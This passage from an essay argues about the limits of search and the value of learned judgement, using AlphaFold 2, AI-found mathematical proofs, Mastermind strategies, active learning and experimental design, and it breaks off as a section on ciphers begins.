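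In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were on the team that assessed the 2020 contest, called the result an astonishing breakthrough. AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the contest. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) tested it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had measured after its training examples and that did not closely resemble them. The median error was about 1.5 ångströms.

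### Prediction without simulating physics

The direct approach is to simulate the forces on every atom, step by step, until the chain settles. By 2021 such simulations had folded only small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, even with approximate physics and specialised computers.

AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution instead. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work badly unless another mutation makes the other smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, even if they are far apart on the chain. *Starting at Go* (2023) explains that researchers can use such correlations across related proteins to infer which amino acids are in contact.

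AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape in four main steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. One database covers more than 2 billion sequences.
2. A neural network builds a table of the relationships between every pair of amino acids and revises it many times. The network's design encourages consistency. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, A cannot be far from C.
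3. A second part of the network turns the table into positions for the atoms.
4. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

The network learned to do this from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. It plays a role similar to learned evaluation in chess. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

A single training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips. The team trained several networks, and this figure doesn't include the experiments that led to the final design. Once trained, a network takes about 0.6 minutes on one graphics processor for a protein of 256 amino acids and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500, not counting the database search. A protein about ten times as long takes about 210 times as long to process, which is consistent with a running time that grows polynomially with length,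 roughly as n^2.3.

### More computing power or a better method

Thompson and colleagues estimated a gain of 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, going from 40 to 87 points would take about 10 million times as much computing power.

However, two of the five systems behind this estimate are AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, so it includes some of the benefit of their better methods as if it came from computing power. With so few systems, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 points.

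An appendix to the study has a better test, which varied the computing power but not the method. The Rosetta@home project used volunteers' computers to generate more and more candidate shapes for each protein. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase in computing power added 0.3 points according to the appendix's table, or 3% according to its text. Even if the gain were 3 full points, raising the score from 40 to 87 would take nearly 5 million billion times as much computing power. Naam was right that more computing power alone brings small returns on this problem, but a better method brought a very large improvement.

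### What AlphaFold left unsolved

Naam's point about exact chemistry also still holds, because AlphaFold 2's success does not make it any easier to solve the Schrödinger equation for a protein. AlphaFold 2 avoids that calculation by learning what the results usually look like, so it is less reliable where it has little relevant evidence.

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known related sequences. The model was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but knowing where a drug sits in a protein is not enough by itself to determine how tightly it binds.

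Motion is another difficulty, because many proteins switch between shapes as they work and some have no fixed shape. Most of AlphaFold 2's training examples came from crystals, which hold a protein still, so Bouatta and colleagues describe the model as predicting the shape a protein is likely to have in a crystal.

A correct prediction also does not explain how the chain folded. *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* (2025) still describes energy landscape theory, which is decades older than AlphaFold, as the major advance in understanding proteins.

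### Decades of laboratory work

AlphaFold 2 also depended on data that nobody could have produced by thought alone. By 2021 laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, each of which took months to years. At six months each, that is 50,000 years of work. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), the work is slow because researchers have to produce enough of the protein, purify it and prepare a suitable sample, and any of these steps can fail. Despite this effort, only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the public database of structures, and many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

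Even a brilliant programmer with a modern computer could not have trained AlphaFold 2 in 1970, when there were very few protein structures to learn from. AlphaFold 2 also relied on sequence data. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, its average score on proteins from the 2020 contest fell by 6.1 points.

But the breakthrough took more than data. The database of structures was public, yet the typical error of the next best team in 2020 was 2.8 ångströms, about three times AlphaFold 2's 0.96. DeepMind's team also got more out of the data. They used an early version of the network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these together with the laboratory structures. This improved accuracy considerably.

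It is less clear how far the same approach can go without a comparable collection of measurements. Bouatta and colleagues thought it fortunate that known structures covered the range of protein shapes well enough to train AlphaFold 2, and questioned whether the method would work as well for other chain molecules, especially RNA.

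## Mathematical proof: search guided by learned judgement

Predicting protein shapes took decades of laboratory measurements, but a computer can check a finished mathematical proof line by line without any experiments. Finding the proof is the hard part, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If exponential growth in search limits the returns to intelligence anywhere, it should do so in mathematics.

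### A cheap check and an enormous search

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 strings of 100 tokens. A computer a trillion times faster could search strings only 2.4 tokens longer.

Checking a proof is easy compared with finding one. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture implies that the number of primes up to n stays very close to what chance would give if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files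 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The P versus NP question is about problems whose answers are quick to check but hard to find. Computational Complexity points out that if P equals NP, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

Myhrvold expected people to keep doing this kind of work. He wrote in Scientific American that machines keep becoming able to solve new classes of problems, but "only with human help".

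### How good guesses lower the base

Suppose a solver gets each step of a proof right with probability p and can't detect a mistake until the end. Finding a proof of n steps then takes about (1/p)^n attempts, so the base of the exponential is 1/p. The table shows the length of proof the solver can expect to find in a million attempts.

| Chance that each step is right | Base | Steps within a million attempts | Steps added by each doubling |
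|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (a random token) | 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 131 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1,375 | 69 |

In every row, the amount of search needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% makes the longest proof that can be found about ten times as long, which no realistic increase in computing power could do.

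A checker such as Lean helps by rejecting invalid steps immediately, but it doesn't show whether a valid step is useful. A solver can keep deriving true statements forever without getting closer to the theorem.

Mathematicians also break long proofs into *lemmas*, smaller results proved on the way to the main one. At 90% accuracy per step, a proof of 1,000 steps would take about 6 × 10^45 attempts in one go. Split into 50 lemmas of 20 steps each, it would take about 410 attempts in total, because the checker confirms each lemma separately, like the clicks on Simon's safe. The solver still has to think of the right lemmas, which can be the hardest part.

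### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a Google DeepMind program, AlphaProof, that looks for proofs in much the same way as AlphaZero looks for chess moves. Each move is a *tactic*, a short Lean command that advances the proof. Suppose the goal is to prove that for any number n, there is a prime larger than n. The search could go like this:

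1. A neural network reads what is already known and what remains to be proved. It proposes six tactics and estimates how many steps are left. One proposal is to let p be the smallest factor, above 1, of n! + 1.
2. Lean tries each tactic. The program discards any that fail and merges any that lead to the same position.
3. The search continues from the most promising positions, with some attention to those it has rarely visited. If it keeps returning to one position, it asks the network for more tactics there.
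4. A later tactic splits the goal in two: p is prime, and p is larger than n. The first part is true because the smallest factor above 1 of any number is prime. The second is true because every number from 2 to n divides n!, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided into n! + 1.
5. Both parts need a proof, so the program concentrates on whichever looks harder.

With six options per step, a ten-step proof has 6^10, or about 60 million, possible paths. A twenty-step proof has about 3.7 quadrillion, but splitting it into two separate ten-step parts reduces the total to about 120 million. AlphaProof rates a split by its longest branch, which encourages it to divide goals into parts of similar difficulty.

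The network first learned from code, mathematical text and 300,000 steps taken from human proofs. Another model then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from its successes. Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, because AlphaProof could learn from disproving false statements.

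Practice greatly reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulated lines of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying the original again. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry this way, each in two to three days. Only five contestants solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof failed on the other two problems, both in combinatorics.

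### Success rates on fixed sets of problems

Hubert and colleagues also measured success on sets of problems kept out of training, using four amounts of computation, given as average times on one of Google's AI chips. Putnam problems come from a competition for undergraduates.

| Budget per problem | Method | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
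| 12 hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The budget grows 360,000-fold from top to bottom, while success rises by 25 points on the Olympiad problems and 28 on the Putnam ones, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase, even with a second method helping. The argument from search costs predicts such slow gains. But the figures also depend on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If the problems were equally hard, they would go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved over a much narrower range of budgets.

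Better judgement made a larger difference. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the Putnam problems in two minutes, while two other provers, Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 1.6% and 5.3% of the same problems at their largest budgets. But acquiring AlphaProof's judgement took about 180,000 chip-days for the main training and the translation of problems, as much compute as it would use on 360 problems at the largest budget.

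Its judgement was also uneven across subjects. Hubert and colleagues report that, at the largest budget, it solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

### Open problems solved in 2026

Competition problems have fairly short solutions that their setters already know, so success on them is limited evidence about research. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in May 2026 an OpenAI model became the first language model to settle a fairly famous open problem, by disproving Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

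Companies have published less about how these later systems work than DeepMind did about AlphaProof. The clearest account, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, concerns a theorem that already had a proof. It reports that a team of Claude agents translated the theorem into Lean in about eleven days by dividing it into a network of smaller theorems that closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof. The agents kept a description of each theorem in ordinary language so that they could find and reuse it.

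Figures for the effort involved are available for two new results. Anthropic reports that its model wrote 14 million tokens to find the core of the subexponential 3-SAT algorithm. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for about 90 years. The token count for that proof is less reliable than the others because it comes from *OpenAI耗时88小时攻克千禧年难题 成本达数百万美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese games site 3DM.

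| Result | Tokens | Equivalent in strings of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the 3-SAT algorithm | 14 million | 140,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 6 billion | 60 million |
| Navier–Stokes | About 130 billion | 1.3 billion |

All of these are negligible next to 10^500. A program that wrote out strings blindly could cover every two-token string with 130 billion tokens, but only about one in 23,000 three-token strings. So the models cannot have found these results by anything like brute force. The comparison doesn't measure how good their judgement was, because almost all of the 10^500 strings are gibberish that any competent writer would avoid.

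The Riemann proof is much longer than any of these examples, but it too consists of small pieces. Sutherland counted 175,187 files, which average about 100 lines each.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A counterexample found in July 2026 is short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials. A map's *Jacobian* is a formula for how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the Jacobian is a constant other than zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture said that it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. This map sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

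(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it is still open in two.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) why brute force was highly unlikely to find this map. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must vanish. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. The map's coefficients are whole numbers between −12 and 12, and about 10^503 maps of this degree have such coefficients.

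Tao also describes how to build the map from simple parts. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. A small change to a pair cannot swap one factor for another, so the map keeps neighbouring points apart. It remains to restrict the construction to three dimensions without spoiling it. There are essentially only three kinds of restriction to try, and one works.

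Tao worked this out after the discovery, and the AI may have found the map another way, but the right idea can reduce 10^503 candidates to a few.

### Whether people are still needed

The model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. This is a clear counterexample to Myhrvold's claim that machines open up new problems only with human help, because the algorithm extends the boundary of computationally hard problems, which is the work he had in mind.

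People contributed more to some of the other results. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question that led to the map. Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, not just know that it is correct. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects them to need years to reconstruct the ideas in Alpöge's 17 million lines. Mathematicians still have work to do, as Myhrvold predicted, but explaining what a machine has found is different from telling it how to find something.

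### What P = NP would still add

In November 2026 Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that "we are running out of examples of real-world problems" that still need P = NP. He asked what P = NP would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that we cannot already do with other methods.

This is an expert's impression rather than a survey finding. A fast method for every NP-hard problem would still provide guarantees that nobody has today, such as a proof that a particular tour of the world's towns is the shortest. But the best known tour is already so close to the shortest that such a proof would have little practical value.

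If Fortnow is right, hard problems limit machines in practice much less than the theory suggests. Proof is a striking example. People expected finding proofs to be one of the main benefits of P = NP, but machines now find important proofs even though nobody knows whether P = NP.

### Successes, failures and open problems

Successful proofs get more attention than failed attempts. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, but a count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Navier–Stokes project is more informative. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it tried its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Six prize problems were open at the time, and OpenAI announced a solution to one. By 3DM's figures, more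 than half of the project's tokens went to the other problems.

OpenAI's agents reached that solution in 88 hours, which may understate the difficulty. The company started the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, which is useful information about where to search. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, with heavy use of AI models from both companies. Buckmaster says that OpenAI told him its model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again whether the model had been trained on his and Alpöge's sessions.

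The Riemann hypothesis result is harder to attribute to selective reporting than earlier successes. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the earlier successes could have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had named this one in advance as a test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That largely answers the objection for this problem, but it doesn't give a success rate for others.

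It is also unknown whether the solved problems had proofs that were unusually easy to find. The Riemann proof may be far longer than necessary, since Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival draft of about 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has many problems. If it can be repaired, then a person could also have proved the hypothesis without AI.

Experts could not tell beforehand how hard the problem would be. In August 2026 Anthropic reported progress on a weaker statement but did not expect its techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Mathematicians would be unable to tell a problem whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down from one that nobody has yet approached in the right way.

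P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow doubts that AI will settle it without new techniques from people. His *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why proving that P and NP differ would be so difficult. The proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including strange ones that look nothing like a search. But Fortnow has misjudged AI before. In 2022 he thought it was far from able to fill in the details of his proofs, and he has since given up predicting what it will prove next.

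Learned judgement may also be less effective where checking is slow. AlphaProof could practise on 80 million statements because Lean checked its attempts automatically. Chemists and engineers often have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right, so they can test far fewer ideas.

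## Mastermind and laboratory experiments: informative questions

When every test takes days, the number of tests needed matters more than the number of ideas considered. A *query* is a question asked of a person or tested against the world, whose answer rules out some hypotheses. A well-chosen query can rule out half of them. If a better reasoner needs far fewer queries than other people, the premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the rest is false wherever answers are slow or difficult to get.

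### Halving the possibilities

Suppose someone knows the right setting of the box with 40 switches and will answer any yes-or-no question about it. Either answer to "Is the first switch up?" rules out half of the trillion settings. Asking about each switch in turn identifies the right setting in 40 questions, whereas testing settings one at a time takes about 550 billion tries on average. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings, but n questions are enough, so someone who can ask twice as many questions can handle twice as many switches.

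Counting the possible answers gives a lower limit. If each answer takes one of r forms, q queries can produce at most r^q different series of answers, and nobody can tell two hypotheses apart if they produce the same series. Identifying one of N hypotheses for certain therefore takes at least

log N / log r

queries in the worst case. No amount of intelligence gets below this limit, but a better instrument can lower it by increasing r. One reading from a gauge with 1,024 distinguishable positions can replace ten yes-or-no questions.

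### Mastermind in five guesses

In the board game Mastermind, one player hides a row of four pegs, each in one of six colours, and the other player tries to guess it. Writing each colour as a digit from 1 to 6 gives 6^4 = 1,296 possible codes, from 1111 to 6666. The reply to a guess has a black peg for each peg of the right colour in the right place, and a white peg for each further peg of the right colour in the wrong place. There are 14 possible replies. Three blacks and one white can't occur, because if three pegs are in the right place, a fourth peg of the right colour must be in the right place too.

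The first guess is correct for only one code. Each of the 13 other replies leads to a second guess, so the second guess is correct for at most 13 codes. The third is correct for at most 13² = 169 and the fourth for at most 13³ = 2,197. Three guesses therefore cover at most 1 + 13 + 169 = 183 codes, and a strategy that always wins needs at least four.

Knuth's *The Computer as Master Mind* (1976) gives a strategy that always wins within five guesses. At each stage, it picks the guess that leaves the fewest possible codes after the least helpful reply. The first guess is 1122, which can leave as many as 256 codes, and no other first guess has a better worst case. Three more guesses can guarantee a win against at most 183 codes, so no strategy can always win within four.

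Here is one of Knuth's games, in which the hidden code is 3632:

| Guess | Reply | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 1 black | 256 |
| 1344 | 1 white | 44 |
| 3526 | 1 black, 2 white | 7 |
| 1462 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 |
| 3632 | 4 black | |

The fourth guess can't be right because it begins with 1, and the reply to 1344 had no black peg, which rules out every code beginning with 1. Knuth called this guess a brilliant stroke. The next table compares it with 4625, which could have won at once.

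| Possible code | Reply to 1462 | Reply to 4625 |
|---|---|---|
| 3632 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 black, 1 white |
| 3662 | 2 black | 1 black, 1 white |
| 4562 | 2 black, 1 white | 1 black, 3 white |
| 4625 | 3 white | 4 black |
| 5532 | 1 black | 2 white |
| 6425 | 1 black, 2 white | 2 black, 2 white |
| 6623 | 2 white | 2 black |

If the fourth guess is 1462, each code that is still possible gives a different reply, so the fifth guess is certain to win. If the fourth guess is 4625, the player might still have to choose between 3632 and 3662. Each of the other possible codes has a similar flaw as a fourth guess.

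A Mastermind player who learned only whether each guess was right or wrong would need about 650 guesses on average. *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (Doerr, Doerr and colleagues, 2012) reports that the best possible strategy averages about 4.34. Good questions cut the number of guesses by more than 99%, but even a superhuman player could barely improve on someone using the strategy in Knuth's paper.

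### Larger boards

With 100 positions and 100 colours, there are 10^200 codes. If the reply gives only the number of black pegs, it has at most 101 forms, and the counting argument requires at least 100 guesses. When each colour occurs exactly once, a simple method needs about 800:

1. For each position, find a colour that is wrong there, to use as a blank. This takes at most 101 guesses.
2. Put one colour in half of the positions and blanks in the rest. The reply shows whether that colour belongs in that half.
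3. Keep halving. Seven guesses are enough to locate one colour, so 700 are enough for all of them.

For n positions and n colours, this takes about n log n guesses. In *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*, Martinsson and Su (2020) proved that a fixed multiple of n is enough, and that only the size of the multiple can be improved. Their method tests several colours in one guess, much like finding counterfeit coins by weighing several together.

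Suppose that genuine coins weigh 10 grams and counterfeits 9, and that any of four coins may be counterfeit. Three weighings on an accurate scale are enough to identify the counterfeits. The first weighs coins 1, 2 and 4 together, the second coins 1, 3 and 4, and the third coins 2, 3 and 4. Each total falls short of 30 grams by the number of counterfeits on the scale. If the first two counts differ, exactly one of coins 2 and 3 is counterfeit, and it is the one in the weighing with the higher count. If they are equal, coins 2 and 3 are of the same kind, so the third count is odd only if coin 4 is counterfeit. In both cases, the remaining coins can then be worked out from the counts.

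In large games, the first guesses are the hardest to make informative. A random guess gets only one position right on average, however long the code is, so the player has to use early guesses to learn how to make better ones. In 1983, Václav Chvátal gave a method that takes about n log n guesses for a code of length n. It took nearly 40 years to find a method whose number of guesses grows linearly with n.

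The value of choosing guesses carefully also depends on how many colours and positions the game has. Doerr and colleagues explain that when there are far fewer colours than positions, random guessing needs at most a constant factor more guesses than the best strategy. With n colours and n positions, any list of guesses fixed in advance needs about n log n guesses.

### Learning from chosen examples

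Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 concentrations of a disinfectant and wants the weakest that kills a certain bacterium. Any stronger concentration also kills it, so testing the middle concentration rules out about half of the candidates. Repeating this on the remaining candidates finds the right one in at most ten tests.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) compares learning from chosen examples with learning from random ones. To predict new cases with an error rate below ε, a learner needs about 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. An error rate of one in a million therefore takes roughly a million random examples or 20 chosen ones.

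A small change to the problem can eliminate this exponential saving. Suppose the disinfectant works only within a window of concentrations. If the window contains just one of the 1,000 concentrations, halving doesn't work, because a failed test doesn't show whether to go higher or lower. Each failure rules out only the concentration tested, so the search may need nearly 1,000 tests. If the window covers at least a tenth of the range, about ten evenly spaced tests will hit it, and fewer than 20 more will locate both edges.

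*The true sample complexity of active learning* argues that such negative results need careful interpretation, because chosen examples often bring exponential savings in the limit. In the disinfectant example, the tests needed to hit a window of a given width are done only once. After that, each doubling of precision takes only one more test per edge. Someone who needs a rough answer about a narrow window gains little from these later savings.

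A different kind of test can also make a hard case easier. Dasgupta describes a problem in which nearly all the examples separate the hypotheses poorly, but a rare second kind splits them in half. A learner who finds a few of these rare examples regains the exponential reduction in the number of tests. They may be hidden among an enormous number of ordinary ones, so the learner benefits from knowing where to look.

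### Learning how a machine works

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads symbols one at a time, changes state according to each symbol, and accepts or rejects the whole sequence. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed how to work out an automaton's design without seeing inside it. The University of Oxford's *DFA learning* describes the method's two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner enters a sequence and sees whether the machine accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete design, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a sequence on which it is wrong.

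The learner tries many beginnings with the same set of endings. If two beginnings lead to different results with the same ending, they left the machine in different states. Once the results are consistent, the learner proposes a design. Each counterexample reveals at least one state that the design lacked, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. The method runs in polynomial time if the counterexamples aren't too long. Without queries, finding the smallest automaton that fits a given list of sequences and results is NP-hard.

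The method depends on the teacher's counterexamples, though. If the machine is a lock that accepts a single six-digit code, finding the code with membership queries alone could take a million tries. One equivalence query can reveal it, because when the learner proposes a machine that accepts nothing, the only possible counterexample is the code. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies these and four other kinds of query. An experiment is most like a membership query, since it gives the result for one case, and nobody supplies scientists with a counterexample to every false theory.

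### Answers that reveal little

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a password is one of a million equally likely candidates, the reply to the first guess is almost certainly "wrong", and it carries about 0.00002 bits on average. A cleverer guesser can't improve on this, because every available question tests only one candidate. The clicks on Simon's safe are valuable because they answer a different kind of question. Designers of secret keys try to make sure that attackers have no such questions to ask, but they sometimes fail. Doerr and colleagues cite work by Focardi and Luccio showing that certain attacks on the software that handles bank PINs resemble an extended game of Mastermind.

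Unreliable answers also carry less information. If an answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong with probability p, a formula due to Claude Shannon limits it to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The table shows roughly how many answers it takes, at best, to pick out one of 1,024 hypotheses reliably.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Most bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
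| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Noise of this kind multiplies the number of queries, but the total still grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. John Langford and co-authors developed the first method of learning from chosen examples that works under arbitrary noise, and showed that it keeps the exponential saving in several settings, including the search for a threshold.

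### The computation behind good questions

Counting queries leaves out the work of interpreting the answers. Stuckman and Zhang, in *Mastermind is NP-Complete*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any code fits a given set of guesses and replies. They start from the problem of choosing a set number of points in a network so that every line has a chosen point at one or both ends. Each point and each line gets its own colour. For each line between two points A and B, they construct a guess containing the colours of A, B and the line, and set the reply to mean that exactly two of these colours are in the code. The code must then contain the colour of at least one of A and B. One more guess fixes the number of point colours in the code, so a code that fits exists only if the network has a suitable set of points.

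A player can avoid this difficulty by asking questions whose replies are easy to interpret, such as ones that test one colour in half of the positions. *Hardness of Mastermind (2011)* notes that Chvátal's strategy needs only a polynomial amount of computation per guess. *On the Algorithmic Complexity of the Mastermind Game with Black-Peg Results (2009)* proves that replies in the version with only black pegs are NP-hard to interpret in general, but it also gives an efficient way to play that version.

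Finding the best questions can be hard too: given an arbitrary list of hypotheses and tests, finding the plan that needs the fewest tests on average is NP-hard. Dasgupta gives a general method for choosing examples but calls it "hopelessly intractable". Knuth's rule avoids most of the computation by looking only one guess ahead. It doesn't achieve the lowest possible average number of guesses, though Knuth thought it probably came very close.

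### Choosing an experiment

*Bayesian experimental design* applies the same idea when some hypotheses are likelier than others and results are uncertain:

1. Give each hypothesis a probability.
2. For each possible experiment, calculate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty on average.
3. Run the experiment with the largest expected reduction for its cost.
4. Update the probabilities in light of the result, and repeat.

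Suppose a cell culture is contaminated. There is a 50% chance that the source is the water, a 25% chance that it is the glassware, and a 12.5% chance each for the air and the nutrients. A technician can test one source at a time. Testing the water first yields one bit of information on average, while testing the air first yields 0.54. Testing the sources from most to least likely takes 1.75 tests on average, and the reverse order takes 2.63.

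The calculation can't help if the true explanation isn't on the list, and thinking of that explanation is a separate task. If the contamination came from the technician's gloves, the first three tests would all be negative, and the method would wrongly identify the last remaining source as the cause.

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues reported in Nature on a laboratory robot that chose its own experiments to work out what certain yeast genes do. Its choices reduced the cost of the experiments 100-fold compared with random choices, and threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment. But they were only about as good as people's choices, so on that small, well-understood problem, competent scientists could already get most of the savings from choosing experiments well.

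There may be more room for improvement where scientists have less information to guide them. There are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible proteins with 100 amino acids, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them. Finding a working design takes 100 tests on average if one design in 100 works, but only ten if one in ten works. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to a variety of targets.

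### The time an experiment takes

Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments, but it can't make bacteria grow faster. If each disinfectant test takes a day, finding the threshold by halving takes ten days, because each test depends on the result of the one before. Running tests side by side saves time but takes more of them:

| Days | Tests needed for 1,000 concentrations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
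| 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 |

In the two-day plan, 31 tests on the first day narrow the threshold to 1/32 of the range, and 31 more on the second day locate it. A laboratory with many machines and little time may reasonably prefer the less selective plan, and this preference reduces the advantage of choosing tests well.

The effect of faster thinking depends on how much of a project is thinking. Suppose a project takes three months of thought and nine months of experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would reduce the total from twelve months to nine. If it also chose experiments so well that a third of them were enough, the project would take three months. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, warn that making some research tasks more productive may do little for science if other tasks remain bottlenecks.

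There are signs of this in how scientists now work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

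The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. It is also unclear whether a growing backlog consists of promising ideas or of easily generated ones that don't deserve a test. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, but that many seemed worth considering. He expected AI to help rank them. Choosing how to rank them is difficult because an easy test of a minor idea competes with an expensive test of an important one. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

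An important reason AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in biology is that its answers are easier to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a program can check large numbers of candidate solutions in mathematics at negligible cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Automated laboratories help somewhat, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. A very capable planner might replace a year-long animal study with a quick chemical measurement, but only after someone had shown that the measurement predicts what happens in the animals, which may itself require year-long studies.

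## Ciphers: problems built to have no shortcut

A *cipher* scrambles a message with a *key*, a secret string of bits, so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. Cipher designers try to ensure that an attacker can only guess at the key and that each wrong guess reveals almost nothing, as with the password in the previous section. If they succeed, finding the key is like opening the box of switches, and the argument that intelligence gains little from search is strongest.

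The most widely used cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES repeats a scrambling step, called a *round*, 10 times for a 128-bit key and 14 times for a 256-bit key. Changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, so a key with 127 bits right and one wrong produces the same sort of gibberish as a random key. Unlike the clicks on Simon's safe, this output doesn't show an attacker which parts of a guess are right.

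### The arithmetic of key length

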